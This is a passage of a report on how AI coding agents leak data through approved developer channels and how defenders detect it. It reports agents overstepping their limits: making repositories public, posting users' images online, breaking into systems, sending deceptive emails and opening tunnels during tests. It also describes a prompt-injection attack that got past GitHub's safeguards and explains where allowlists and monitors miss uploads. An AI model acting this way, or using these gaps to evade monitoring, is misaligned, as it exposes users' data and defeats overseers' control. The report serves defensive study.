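# Detecting data exfiltration by AI agents through legitimate developer channels

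## What is a leak through an approved developer channel?

An AI coding agent is a language model that acts through tools such as a shell (a text window for running commands), git (the program most software teams use to track versions of their code) or web requests. It often takes many steps without a person approving each one. Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a bug and open a pull request, which is a proposal to merge changed code into a project. The agent reads the project's files, edits a few and runs the tests. It then runs git push, which copies the changes to a repository (a project's store of files and their history) on a hosting service such as GitHub. The agent uses the developer's credentials, so GitHub treats the push as the developer's.

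The same command could also leak data. If the agent's changes include a configuration file with a password in it, the push uploads the password along with the bug fix. If the agent pushes to a public copy of the project instead of the company's private one, anyone can read the private code. In both cases, the network log shows an encrypted connection from a developer's machine to GitHub, roughly as it would for a correct push.

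An approved channel is a service or tool that the organization allows for ordinary work, such as GitHub. Other common examples are package registries, where developers publish and download shared libraries, and build systems, which turn source code into running software. Webhooks, which are web addresses where one service automatically posts messages about events in another, and model hubs, where teams share trained AI models, are also common. MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues attackers' techniques, lists code repositories, text-sharing sites and webhooks among the routes attackers use to take data out, along with transfers to another account on the same cloud service. An attacker's transfers to a popular service can blend in because machines on the network already connect to it, and firewall rules may already permit the traffic. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Defending against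 data exfiltration threats* (2023) contains the same warning about approved cloud and web providers.

The technical word for a leak is exfiltration, and official bodies use it in two ways. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines it as the "unauthorized transfer of information from a system", and OpenSSF's *Exfiltration* (2025), a glossary entry from an open-source security foundation, repeats this wording. NIST's guidance on preventing exfiltration, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *SC-7(10) Prevent Exfiltration*, covers both intentional and unintentional transfers. In MITRE's catalogue, exfiltration involves an adversary who is trying to steal data. An agent that accidentally pushes a key to a public repository has exfiltrated it in NIST's sense, even though nobody was trying to steal it. NIST's sense suits agents better, because the damage depends on where the data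 went and who can now read it.

### What can leak

Secrets are short strings that grant access, such as passwords, tokens and API keys (an API is the interface through which one program calls another). A GitHub access token can be as short as 40 characters. Source code is far larger. A million lines of 40 characters each take up about 40 megabytes before compression. Model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, are larger still. A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes, or 3.5 billion times the size of that token.

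Given these sizes, an alarm for unusually large uploads might catch the weights but would miss the token, which fits into a commit message (the note a developer attaches to a change) or a web address. Code falls between the two in size. A single file may hold the valuable part of a product and still look much like any other file that a developer pushes that day.

Late detection also helps more with a leaked key than with leaked code or weights, because an organization can cancel the key and issue a new one but can't cancel code or weights that someone else has copied. Detecting a leaked key an hour later may still prevent most of the harm.

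### Three causes

The simplest cause is a mistake. The agent picks the wrong repository, commits a file that should have stayed local, or pastes a log containing a token into a public bug report. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), describes a similar human mistake, in which an employee mistypes an email address and sends a sensitive document to a competitor.

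In other cases, an outsider plants the instructions through prompt injection. The outsider hides them in material that an agent reads, such as a bug report, a web page or a library's documentation, so that the agent follows them as if they came from its user. The outsider needs no password because the agent already has the developer's. *AI Insider Threat* (McDaniel, 2026) compares agents with CISA's accidental, negligent and collusive insiders. Collusion seems a poor fit for prompt injection, since CISA treats it as a kind of malicious threat in which the insider works with an outside party. Phishing is a closer comparison, and CISA classes an employee's unwitting click on a bad link as accidental.

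An agent can also overstep its task with no outsider involved. It might send private code to an external service to diagnose an error, or use a more powerful key it finds in a file because the key it was given does not work. McDaniel points out that the identity an organization assigns to an agent covers only part of what the agent can reach, because keys left in settings files, logs and open command-line sessions let it act as someone else. Morey Haber of the security company BeyondTrust told SecureWorld, in *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026), that agents with broad, lasting permissions can expose data or exceed their intended scope without anyone intending it.

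The traces a leak leaves depend on its cause. Data pushed by mistake is usually unobscured, since nothing in the task called for hiding it. An outsider who writes the agent's instructions can ask for the data to be disguised and choose where it goes. An agent that oversteps may leave a series of sensible-looking steps toward its user's goal, which makes the one unauthorized step hard to pick out. The incidents described in the next section do not always fit a single cause, and a defender looking at a single upload often cannot tell what caused it.

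### Is an agent an insider?

The security field that deals with harm from those with legitimate access is called insider threat. McDaniel, who works for GitGuardian, a company that sells tools for finding leaked secrets, argues that the field should include AI agents. He says that CISA, NIST and CERT (a security research division at Carnegie Mellon University) all define an insider by access rather than malice, so an agent with trusted access qualifies.

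Official definitions support his view that an insider threat need not involve malice. CISA counts negligent and accidental harm as insider threats. NIST's glossary entry for *insider threat* covers the use of authorized access to do harm "wittingly or unwittingly". CERT's *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk* (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021) includes anyone with access who could damage the organization "either maliciously or unintentionally". Britain's National Protective Security Authority once used a narrower definition, which required a person to exploit, or intend to exploit, legitimate access for unauthorized purposes, but it has since replaced that definition.

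The texts support McDaniel less on who can be an insider. CISA defines an insider as "any person" with access or inside knowledge, and CERT defines one as an "individual". NIST's *insider* entry has several definitions, but only one could include software: "an entity inside the security perimeter" that is authorized to use a system and uses it in a way that those who granted the authorization did not approve. This definition fits the misdirected push well, but it is narrower than the others because it applies only after the misuse has happened.

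CISA's September 2026 revision of its main insider guide does not address this question. According to SecureWorld and Infosecurity Magazine, the new material on AI covers its use to manipulate or deceive, but does not assess its wider role in insider incidents. Governments have published advice on agents separately, including a guide to adopting them that the NSA (2026) released with Australia's cyber security centre and others. Some security chiefs have gone further than the agencies. Rex Booth of the identity-management company SailPoint told SecureWorld that the insider category now includes AI agents.

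For detection, the label matters less than the test for applying it. If the test is access, a defender can treat an agent's upload as a leak without establishing a motive, and the tools built for human insiders are a natural place to start. But those tools come from programs that also monitor employees' circumstances. Gardner and colleagues advise organizations to review a departing employee's activity for at least 30 days on either side of the departure, and 90 days where the records exist. CISA lists missed promotions and dismissal among the grievances behind deliberate harm. An agent has no notice period or career, so these checks don't apply to it, and the defender has only technical records to use.

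Even those records can mislead about who acted, because the hosting service may record only the developer's name when an agent uses that developer's login. Booth says that with legitimate credentials, it is "incredibly difficult" to separate malice from a simple mistake or a hijacked account. When an agent shares the login, the agent's own actions are another possible explanation.

### How defenders look for leaks

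Content inspection checks outgoing data for patterns, such as the fixed characters that begin some keys, or for matches with known sensitive material. It is the core of data loss prevention (DLP) software, which looks for sensitive data in storage, in use or on its way out, and then warns or blocks. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security cautions that encryption can easily defeat tools that rely on matching strings of text.

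A behavioral baseline is a statistical record of what a user or agent normally does, which a defender compares with new activity. Gardner and colleagues recommend comparing employees with their own past behavior and with others in the same job, and they warn that a baseline may treat a theft already in progress as normal. Some rules use a fixed threshold instead. Elastic's *GitHub Exfiltration via High Number of Repository Clones by User* alerts when one account makes 25 or more clones (full copies) of repositories.

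Egress monitoring records and filters traffic that leaves a network or a sandbox, the closed-off environment in which many agents run. Defenders check the traffic's destination, its volume and sometimes its content. In the strictest form, they keep a list of permitted destinations, called an allowlist, and block traffic to all others.

Some organizations add canaries, which are fake secrets or marked documents that nobody has a reason to touch. If a canary is used or appears elsewhere, it reveals a leak.

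### Measuring a detector

Any of these methods will miss some leaks and flag some harmless work. In an invented example, agents make 1,000 pushes in a week, 20 of which leak something, and a detector examines them all.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real leaks | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Harmless pushes | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of real leaks that the detector flags (16 of 20, or 80%). The false-positive rate is the share of harmless events that it flags (49 of 980, or 5%). Precision is the share of flagged events that are real leaks (16 of 65, or about 25%). The base rate is the share of all events that are leaks (20 of 1,000, or 2%).

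The same 49 mistakes look very different when measured by false-positive rate and by precision. A vendor can truthfully advertise that its product wrongly flags only one in twenty harmless pushes, while the analyst who reads the alarms finds that three in four are false. Precision also falls as leaks become rarer, and the real leak rate is probably lower than the 2% assumed here. Overall accuracy is an even worse guide, because a detector that never flagged anything would classify 98% of pushes correctly, compared with 94.7% for this one.

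Recall is the hardest of these figures to obtain. An organization can calculate its precision by investigating all 65 alarms, but to calculate its recall it must also know about the four leaks that raised no alarm. That generally requires a test with planted leaks.

### Why ordinary signs of a leak fail here

Gardner and colleagues describe a case in which an employer misread clear signs of data theft. A financial analyst came into the office every Sunday and copied 20,000 mortgage applicants' records to a flash drive that company policy prohibited. His employer noticed the odd hours but thought he was a hard worker. Over two years he downloaded and sold more than two million records.

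MITRE's *Detection Strategy for Exfiltration to Code Repository* (2025) advises defenders to look for large file reads followed by uploads to a hosting service, commands that package files before an upload, and pushes outside developers' working hours. These are reasonable signs of a human thief or malicious software, but an agent can leak data through git without showing any of them. An agent's ordinary work can also resemble them, because a coding agent reads much of a project before changing any code, git compresses data during a normal push, and people leave agents running overnight.

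Sensitive content doesn't reliably indicate a leak either. Developers are supposed to push source code, and a team that publishes models uploads weights to a model hub on purpose. Secrets also leave the machine constantly, because programs log in to services by sending them tokens. The agent has the developer's login, so its identity is valid. The destination is on the allowlist because work would stop without it. An allowlist entry for GitHub as a whole covers the company's own tenant (its account within the shared service) and any stranger's account.

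Mika Aalto of the security company Hoxhunt told SecureWorld that searching for insiders is like looking for "needles in boxes of needles", because the people being watched are authorized users doing their jobs. With agents, the defender has to judge whether this particular data was allowed to go to this particular repository for this particular task. A correct delivery also has sensitive content, a valid identity and an allowed destination, so none of these alone indicates a leak.

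## How have AI agents leaked data so far, and who noticed?

Outside researchers searching for exposed data, or companies reviewing their own logs weeks or months later, discovered most of the publicly known leaks by AI agents. Published accounts rarely mention an alert during the leak.

### Screenshots posted for reviewers

In one of the largest cases, developers asked coding agents to change part of a user interface and attach before-and-after screenshots to the pull request so that colleagues could check the result. GitHub accepts such images only through its web page, and agents work from the command line, so some agents posted the images in public repositories instead. *PixelLeak*, a September 2026 study by the security company Glow, counted more than 13,000 internal images in more than 900 repositories, from developers at over 300 organizations.

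Glow reproduced the behavior with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on a private test version of the game Minesweeper. The agent reasoned that GitHub fetches images without logging in, so reviewers would see a broken image if the file stayed in a private repository. It created a new public repository and put two screenshots there. The agent overstepped because its user wanted reviewers to see the screenshots but had not asked it to make them public.

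In 93% of cases, the images were in a repository under an employee's own username, outside the accounts that a company's security team watches. At a manufacturer with more than 100,000 employees, an agent running on a developer's laptop created a public repository in the developer's personal account and posted screenshots that showed a utility company's billing records. The security team did not spot it, and the images were still online when Glow got in touch. Even a team that searched the right account could have missed some images, because those attached to a release (a packaged version offered for download) don't appear in the repository's list of files. Secret scanners would not have helped much either, since they check text, not images.

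In early July, agents working for several engineers at one software vendor began using the workaround to post screenshots publicly. Within a week, more than a dozen agents had saved the method as a skill, a set of reusable instructions, and applied it to every development ticket. They uploaded over a thousand screenshots and recordings, some showing features that were weeks or months from release. Glow began notifying organizations on September 9, so some of this material may have been public for about two months. A behavioral baseline built in August would have included these uploads as normal activity. Gardner and colleagues warn of the same problem with human thieves.

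Glow writes that no security team caught the leak, but it searched for images that were still public, so it would probably have missed a company that had noticed its images and deleted them in August. Glow also did not name the organizations, as Markovic (2026) points out in *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos*, so outsiders can't check what monitoring they had. About a third of the organizations had developers running gitshot, a small tool that publishes screenshots for code reviews. In several large organizations an agent found the tool by itself, but people may have posted some of the other images.

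### Passwords saved in a settings file

Another group of leaks involved both an agent and a person. Claude Code asks for permission before it runs an unfamiliar command. If the developer answers "Yes, and don't ask again", Claude Code saves the command word for word in a settings file in the project's folder. If the command contains a database password, the file does too, and anyone who later pushes the folder to a public repository publishes the password.

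*Claude Code speichert Passwörter in Freigaben* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company Apiiro searched GitHub for this file in November 2026 and found 104,185 public copies, of which 1,122 contained a real secret. Apiiro also searched older versions of the files, settings that teams share on purpose and saved transcripts of agents' sessions, which brought the total to 2,539 secrets in 1,994 repositories, including database passwords, cloud keys and tokens for publishing packages. Longer files were more likely to contain a secret because approvals accumulate as a developer keeps using the agent. About one in ten files over 8 kilobytes contained one, compared with fewer than one in 500 of those under 500 bytes.

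When Claude Code creates the file, it tries to keep it private by adding its name to a list of files that git should ignore. That list applies only to the computer it is on, so the protection disappears when someone copies the project to another machine. The protection also fails if the file is already in the repository, because git keeps tracking it, and the developer may publish each new approval with the next push.

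Claude helped write a commit (a saved set of changes) that altered the settings file in 539 of the affected repositories. The Ukrainian outlet InternetUA's *Claude Code допоміг злити на GitHub 31 тисячу паролів і ключів* (2026) gives a narrower figure of 263 repositories in which the agent, or the version of it that runs inside GitHub's automation, made the commit that contained the secrets. In many of the others, a person probably pushed the file to GitHub. A monitor that recorded only the agent's actions would then show a harmless write to a local file and miss the push that leaked it.

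InternetUA reports that GitGuardian, in a separate count, found 31,088 distinct secrets in 23,276 repositories, and that 5,343 of the secrets, or 17%, still worked at the time. Apiiro did not test the credentials it found, according to IT Post's *「次から聞かないで」で鍵まで保存。Claude Codeの設定ファイルから秘密情報2,539件、Apiiroが公表* (2026), so its total may include many that their owners had already revoked.

The settings file also reached npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, where the AI security company Lakera scanned about 46,500 packages and found it in 428. TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) reports that 30 packages contained live credentials. Lakera credits Kirill Efimov with first spotting the files, which he had posted about on LinkedIn.

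These discoveries took a long time to lead to a response. Users began reporting the behavior to Anthropic in August 2025, about 15 months before Apiiro's count. After the count, Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code, wrote that his team was considering a simple built-in scan for secrets, but he gave no date.

Existing tools could have found most of these secrets. Apiiro ran two widely used scanners, gitleaks and TruffleHog, on the 1,122 files. Both missed 215 of them, often because a password typed into a command can look like an ordinary word. At least one scanner therefore flagged the other 907 (81%). For those files, probably nobody ran a scanner before the push, or nobody acted on its result.

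GitGuardian has also compared commits made with and without an agent. TFiR's *AI Code Is Leaking 29M Secrets* reports that in 2025, 3.2% of commits made with Claude Code's help leaked a secret, against 1.5% of commits by people alone. The agent may not have caused the difference, since people who use agents may be less experienced or may commit more code at a time. The rates also describe public GitHub, where anyone can read a committed secret, and may not apply to pushes to a company's private repositories.

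### An assistant that admitted the leak

*'I leaked secrets'* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that could not find its configuration file during a routine code review, so it read all the variables set on the computer, including live passwords. Over 10 sessions it repeatedly read entire configuration files, exposing passwords for production systems and tokens for a human resources system. The assistant itself admitted the leak.

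A single read of this kind would look like ordinary work, but a defender could look for the repetition across 10 sessions. The repetition also suggests that nothing effective stopped the assistant after the first. Udinmwen attributes it to a lack of institutional memory, in which agents ignore warnings they have received before. An admission is useful evidence for an investigator, but it is a poor substitute for an alarm because it comes after the exposure and somebody has to read it.

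### ChatGPT users' images

On September 25, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had leaked users' data. *OpenAI models posted user images online in latest security episode* (Mills, 2026) reports 53 instances in which agents took images that people had put into ChatGPT and posted them to image-hosting sites. The images came from OpenAI's internal training and testing systems and belonged to users who had not opted out of training on their data. OpenAI excludes business customers' data from training by default.

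OpenAI declined to say when the agents posted the images or whether the images showed real people, according to The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI investigates rogue AI agents after ChatGPT user images leaked*, a Reuters report from September 2026. The Brussels Times' *OpenAI admits to posting ChatGPT users' photos online* (2026) notes that it isn't clear whether the number 53 refers to images or to users who may each have uploaded several. OpenAI had put the images through a filter meant to break the link to their owners, but that would not necessarily help if a face or a name was visible in the image.

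The disclosure came out of a wider review of agents' activity, which OpenAI began after its agents broke into the model hub Hugging Face in July. Reuters' sources said staff were still finding previously unknown cases in internal logs. They had found roughly two dozen incidents of undesirable behavior by mid-September, and OpenAI expected the review to take months. OpenAI had released its first reports on such behavior nine days before the images became public. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Says Its Models Searched GitHub for Leaked API Keys During Training*, counts six of these reports, which describe behavior such as uploading data publicly and bypassing network limits.

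Without the posting dates, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how long the images were online before the company noticed. Another incident from the same review gives some idea of the delay. OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian government health data portal in June. According to Australia's prime minister, OpenAI discovered the break-in in August and reported it on September 10 by email to a general government inbox.

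Unlike the screenshot leak, the image leak would probably have been missed by an outside researcher searching the web, because the agents posted the images under links that the hosting sites did not list publicly. OpenAI had the evidence in its logs, but that does not mean anyone would read them in time. It had also lost control of the copies, so it had to ask the hosting companies to remove them. Most of the images are now offline, but some were still up on September 25.

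### Instructions planted by outsiders

Leaks caused by prompt injection are better documented in demonstrations than in crimes. In July 2026, the researcher Sasi Levi of Noma Security published *GitLost*, which describes an attack on GitHub Agentic Workflows, a service in which an AI agent responds automatically to events in a repository. The workflow in the attack ran when someone assigned an issue (a bug report or request) to a person. Its agent could read the organization's other repositories, including private ones, and post comments.

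Noma's researchers opened an issue in a public repository that looked like a request from a sales executive. The agent read it, fetched a file from a private repository and posted the contents in a public comment. GitHub had safeguards against this, but the researchers got past them by changing the wording. The person who opened the issue needed no password or access to the organization.

This leak left a complete record on GitHub, consisting of the issue, the log of the agent's run and the comment. But the agent ran inside GitHub's automation service, so none of the data had to pass through the company's own network, and an egress monitor there would have had nothing to inspect. Someone reading the comment could have recognized the private text, but the account and the commenting tool were both authorized. The leak depended on an agent that handled strangers' requests and could also read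 private repositories. Organizations can avoid that combination, so the demonstration does not show that every such workflow is exposed.

In February 2026, the security company Mitiga demonstrated a leak that left the audit log empty. Its researchers built a malicious test skill that made an agent send out a codebase. Detecting such a leak requires a separate source of evidence, such as a network record, whereas in GitLost the defender has to pick out the leak among many authorized comments.

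In August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a popular tool for building software, on npm. The code collected secrets from the machines of developers who installed it, and prompted any AI agents it found there to search for valuable files. The malicious code, not the agents, then uploaded what had been gathered to new public repositories in the victims' own GitHub accounts.

Both the Nx attackers and Glow's helpful agents left new public repositories under developers' own usernames. A rule that flagged such repositories could catch both, but only if the organization knew its employees' personal accounts. It would also flag new public repositories for hobby projects.

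### Publishing during security tests

Agents have also published to public services without leaking confidential data. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes how Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public registry during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the test to the internet. The upload shows that an agent can complete every step needed to publish on a registry, and an agent leaking private code or a password in a package would follow much the same steps.

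In another set of tests, monitoring did raise an alarm. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, documented 19 actions in July 2026 that could have compromised real people or organizations. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The actions included creating fake GitHub identities and sending deceptive emails. The institute traced all 19 to a few connected behaviors, so they are not 19 separate incidents.

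In one of its two actions, GPT-5.6 Sol used a public tunneling service, which makes a machine inside a closed environment reachable from the internet. OpenAI reports that the institute identified the activity on July 28, after its security monitoring detected an unusual data transfer. The attempt failed, and there was no evidence that any outside system had used the connection.

The institute noticed within the same month, much sooner than most leaks from ordinary work were noticed. The setting probably helped, because there are few reasons to send data out of a test environment, so an unexpected transfer stands out more than it would on a developer's laptop.

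### Who finds leaks, and which ones stay hidden

These cases can't show how often monitoring works. When a tool blocks a push that contains a password, the developer removes the password and nobody announces it. Failures are much more likely to become public, so a low count of reported alarms is weak evidence that alarms fail.

The companies that found these leaks, Glow, Apiiro, GitGuardian, Lakera, Noma and Mitiga, all sell security, and a large number of leaks is good for their business. This affects which leaks they look for and how they describe them, but it doesn't make their counts wrong, and anyone can check whether a public file contains a password. Even a careful count of exposed files doesn't measure a detector's recall, which requires a test with planted leaks.

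Outside researchers are also more likely to find some kinds of leak than others. They can search public GitHub and npm, where mistakes and clumsy workarounds end up, but not a stranger's private repository, where a careful thief would send stolen code. The published cases may therefore understate deliberate theft. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* reviewed more than 7,200 public reports and verified 344 cases of harm to organizations between September 2023 and May 2026. Of these, 188 (55%) involved no outside attacker. Cyera sells DLP software, and its count covers all kinds of damage, not only leaks. Its sample has the same weakness, because a theft that nobody discovered produces no report.

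| Case | What got out, and where it went | Who noticed | Time until someone noticed | Alarm or scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshots | 13,000+ internal images, to public GitHub repositories | Glow | Up to about two months at one vendor | Security teams had not spotted it, according to Glow |
| Settings files | 2,539 secrets in Apiiro's count, to public GitHub repositories | Users, then security companies | Reports from August 2025, Apiiro's count in November 2026 | In Apiiro's later test, two scanners together flagged 907 of 1,122 files |
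| Password case | Production passwords and HR tokens, exposed in an assistant's sessions | The assistant admitted it | The behavior recurred across 10 sessions | No effective block after the first session |
| ChatGPT images | 53 instances, to image-hosting sites | OpenAI, during a log review | OpenAI has not given the posting dates | Log review found it afterwards |
| GitLost | A file from a private repository, to a public GitHub comment | Noma, which staged it | Demonstration | GitHub's safeguards failed |
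| Mitiga's skill | A codebase, sent out by an agent | Mitiga, which staged it | Demonstration | The audit log was empty |
| UK tests | No known leak; a test server opened to the internet | The UK AI Security Institute | Within the month | Monitoring flagged an unusual data transfer |

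## What can a defender see when an agent sends data to an approved service?

When an agent uploads data, a company can look for evidence on the agent's machine, on the network and at the service that received the data. The service usually has the best record, but it generally shows that record only to the owner of the receiving account. If the data went to someone else's account, the company has to rely on evidence from the machine and the network.

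### What each layer of the network reveals

Suppose an agent at a company called Acme is working on a private project called billing. It uses git push to send the project to Acme's repository on GitHub. Later, after reading planted instructions, it pushes the same project to an outsider's repository, also on GitHub.

Before connecting, the machine looks up github.com in DNS, the internet's directory of names and addresses. It then opens a connection encrypted with TLS, the protocol behind https addresses. While setting up that connection, the machine normally sends the server's name unencrypted, so a network monitor can record github.com even if it missed the DNS lookup. A newer TLS extension, Encrypted Client Hello, can hide the name. TLS encrypts the rest of the web address, including the account and repository.

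A defender can learn a little more from byte counts. Git sends only what the receiving repository lacks, so a routine push to Acme's repository might take a few kilobytes, while the first push to an empty repository carries the project's whole history. A sudden large push is a useful clue, but teams also produce one whenever they set up a legitimate new repository, and a leaked password adds almost nothing to the size of a push.

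To read the full address, a company needs a decrypting proxy, a server that all of the machine's web traffic must pass through. The proxy decrypts each request and re-encrypts it before sending it on. The company can reliably tell the two pushes apart only from the proxy's log.

| Record | Push to Acme's repository | Push to the outsider's repository |
|---|---|---|
| DNS lookup | github.com | github.com |
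| TLS server name | github.com | github.com |
| Bytes sent | Usually a few kilobytes | The whole history, if the repository is empty |
| Decrypted address | github.com/acme/billing.git | github.com/outsider/billing.git |

An ordinary allowlist checks the hostname, so an entry for github.com permits both pushes. Anthropic warns in Claude Code's documentation that allowing broad domains such as github.com can create paths for exfiltration. Even the hostname may be wrong, because the filter in Claude Code's sandbox accepts the name that the connecting program supplies. Anthropic acknowledges that a program could supply a false name to reach a host outside the list.

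Many developers connect git to GitHub over SSH, an encrypted protocol that a web proxy can't read. The network log then shows a connection to GitHub and how much data it carried, but nothing about the repository.

MITRE's *Exfiltration Over Web Service* (2020), in its entry on code repositories, recommends web proxies that block unauthorized external services. These don't help when the service is authorized but the data goes to the wrong account. MITRE also suggests looking for connections that send far more data than they receive, but a normal git push does that too. Its detection strategy includes an upload volume threshold that readers must set themselves.

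### Byte counts in the Grok Build case

In July 2026, a pseudonymous researcher discovered that Grok Build, xAI's coding agent, was uploading developers' entire repositories to the company's cloud storage. *What xAI's Grok Build CLI Actually Sends to xAI* (cereblab, 2026) describes running the agent on a 12 GB repository of random files and routing its traffic through a decrypting proxy.

During the session, the agent sent 196,705 bytes (about 192 KB) to the model. It also sent 5,476,083,317 bytes (5.48 GB) to a storage address, in 73 chunks of about 75 MB each. The figure of 5.1 GB in most news reports comes from cereblab, which used binary gigabytes. The agent sent about 27,800 times as much data to storage as to the model. The model can't have read the files, since 192 KB is far too small to hold them. Because cereblab stopped recording while the upload was still running, 5.48 GB is a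 minimum.

A company without a decrypting proxy would have seen less. Model requests and storage uploads went to the same hostname, cli-chat-proxy.grok.com, and only the encrypted part of the address distinguished them. The network log would have shown one total of about 5.48 GB, which would still stand out to anyone who knew that a session normally sends a few hundred kilobytes. An allowlist would not have stopped the upload, because the agent needs that hostname to reach its model.

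Uploads of smaller repositories would have been much harder to notice. In another test, cereblab told the agent to reply "OK" without opening any files, but the agent uploaded a 47-file repository with its full history in a single request of 152,102 bytes. Uploading all of a second repository took only 31,743 bytes, about half the size of the largest single model request in the 12 GB session (60,394 bytes).

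Where a defender counts the bytes also matters. At first, cereblab measured the traffic of a single process, found less than 1 MB and concluded that the large uploads had failed. It retracted that conclusion, which was wrong because a separate process was handling uploads, some of which went directly to Google's storage servers. A count for the whole machine would have included those uploads.

Grok Build also kept a log on the user's machine, where a commenter on the write-up, wetlink, found 339 queued repository uploads. Some came from a session that covered the user's whole home directory. A queue entry shows that the agent prepared an upload, but not that the upload arrived. It also identifies the folder, which a network log can't do without decryption.

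xAI switched off the uploads from its own servers soon after cereblab published. According to Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026), which uses the company's newer name, Elon Musk promised to delete all the user data uploaded until then. The company also said that it never retained code from customers with zero-data-retention agreements. The developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes a later statement that the company had respected users' choice to disable data upload. When cereblab turned off the setting called "Improve the model", the uploads continued, so the statement may refer to a different setting.

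Axios notes that it is unclear how many users the uploads affected, how long xAI stored the data and whether anyone accessed it. A customer can't determine the last two from its own logs, since the storage and any access happened on xAI's side.

### Telling the company's account from a stranger's

GitHub can close part of the gap that an allowlist leaves for companies that use Enterprise Managed Users, an arrangement in which the employer owns its developers' GitHub accounts. The company's decrypting proxy adds a header naming the company's enterprise to every request to GitHub. If the request uses a login from outside that enterprise, GitHub refuses it. GitHub's *Enterprise access restrictions with corporate proxies is now generally available* (2025) announced the feature in September, and GitHub's *Enterprise access restrictions now supports multiple enterprises* (2025) announced a month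 later that it had been extended to companies with up to 20 enterprises.

In the Acme example, GitHub would refuse the second push because the outsider's token does not belong to Acme. GitHub writes an event to the company's audit log for each such refusal, which could alert a defender. For privacy reasons, the event leaves out the user's name. It includes the network address only if the company has turned that option on, so an investigator may have to use the proxy's log to identify the machine.

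In the screenshot leak, agents posted images to repositories under employees' own usernames. With this restriction in place, GitHub would have refused those uploads if they went through the company's proxy. An agent might then have looked for another image host.

The restriction is off by default, and it doesn't affect a laptop whose traffic bypasses the proxy. It can't cover git over SSH, so GitHub advises companies that want to restrict SSH connections to block them entirely. It also doesn't apply to the build machines that GitHub hosts, because their traffic starts outside the company's network.

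The restriction also checks who is logging in but not where the data is going. GitHub separately prevents managed accounts from writing to repositories outside their enterprise, so the two rules together keep most pushes inside the company. An agent could still push payroll code to an internal repository that every employee can read.

GitHub's *IP allow list coverage for EMU namespaces in general availability* (2026) describes a control that lets a company block access to managed users' own repositories from outside its approved network addresses, whichever credential is used. This helps if an agent leaks a token and a stranger tries to use it from elsewhere, but it has no effect on an upload that starts inside the company.

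Rules for individual repositories come closest to checking whether an upload fits the task. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a git proxy for the web version of Claude Code, which runs in Anthropic's cloud. The proxy attaches the login token only after checking that a push is going to the branch (a parallel line of changes within a repository) configured for the session. Similarly, GitHub's cloud agent can push only to branches whose names begin with copilot/, according to Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent*.

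These rules would stop the agent from pushing to the wrong repository, but not from including a secret in a push to the right one. If the repository is public, anyone can read the agent's branch as soon as the agent pushes it.

### The records each channel leaves

Git push is only one route out. Other channels use different requests, and some of them never touch the company's network.

| Channel | Request | Main record and its holder | Where a company can stop it |
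|---|---|---|---|
| Git push | POST over HTTPS, or SSH | Command log (company); audit log (owner of the receiving account) | Git proxy, tenant restriction |
| Pull requests, issues, gists | POST to GitHub's API | The post and GitHub's logs (owner of the receiving account) | Token permissions, tenant restriction |
| Publishing a package | PUT to npm, or POST to PyPI | Registry's log (registry); command log (company) | Publishing tokens kept off agents' machines |
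| Installing through a mirror | GET to the mirror | Access log (company) | The mirror |
| Build logs and artifacts | Upload from the build machine | Build record (repository's owner, through the build service) | Approval before a build runs |
| Webhooks | POST from the agent, or from the service itself | Proxy log (company); service's audit log (account owner) | Proxy, limits on who can add webhooks |
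| Model hubs | POST to the hub, plus file uploads to storage | Hub's log (account owner) | Read-only tokens |

GET, POST and PUT are types of web request. A GET mainly fetches data, while POST and PUT mainly send it. Encryption hides the type along with the rest of the request.

#### Git push

GitHub's enterprise audit log can record pushes to the company's own repositories. GitHub has traditionally kept these entries for seven days, so a company can use them to investigate a month-old leak only if it copied them elsewhere before they were deleted. A push to an outsider's repository doesn't appear in the company's log.

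The remaining place to look is the machine itself. MITRE suggests auditd, Linux's built-in audit system, which can record each git push command. On Windows, it suggests Sysmon, a free Microsoft tool that records new processes, network connections and DNS lookups. A command log usually won't show the full destination address, because developers and agents tend to type a nickname such as "origin" instead. The address is in the project's git settings, which an agent can edit before a push and change back afterwards, so an investigator also needs a record of those edits.

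#### Pull requests, issues and gists

GitHub's command-line tool creates many pull requests and issues through GraphQL, a type of API in which every request goes to the same address. Even if the proxy decrypts the traffic, it can't identify the repository from the address. It has to read the body of the request, which may contain an internal code for the repository instead of its name.

A company can register a webhook to have GitHub send it a copy of every new issue and comment in its own repositories. In a case like GitLost, the copy would include the text of the leaked file.

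A GitHub gist is a snippet of text or code that belongs to a user's account, not to an organization, so an employer has little access to records of gists in personal accounts. GitHub also offers "secret" gists, but anyone with the link can open one.

#### Publishing a package

npm uses the same hostname, registry.npmjs.org, for downloads and uploads. An allowlist entry that lets an agent install packages therefore lets it publish them too, provided it has a publishing token. PyPI, the main registry for Python, accepts uploads at upload.pypi.org, so a hostname filter can block publishing without blocking installation.

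Uploads to PyPI go to a subdomain, so whether an allowlist entry for pypi.org permits them depends on how the filter matches domains. In the firewall around GitHub's cloud agent, an entry for a domain also covers its subdomains, according to GitHub, so a custom entry for pypi.org would permit uploads. In the local version of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, an entry with no wildcard matches only that exact name, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, so the same entry would leave uploads blocked.

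#### Installing through a mirror

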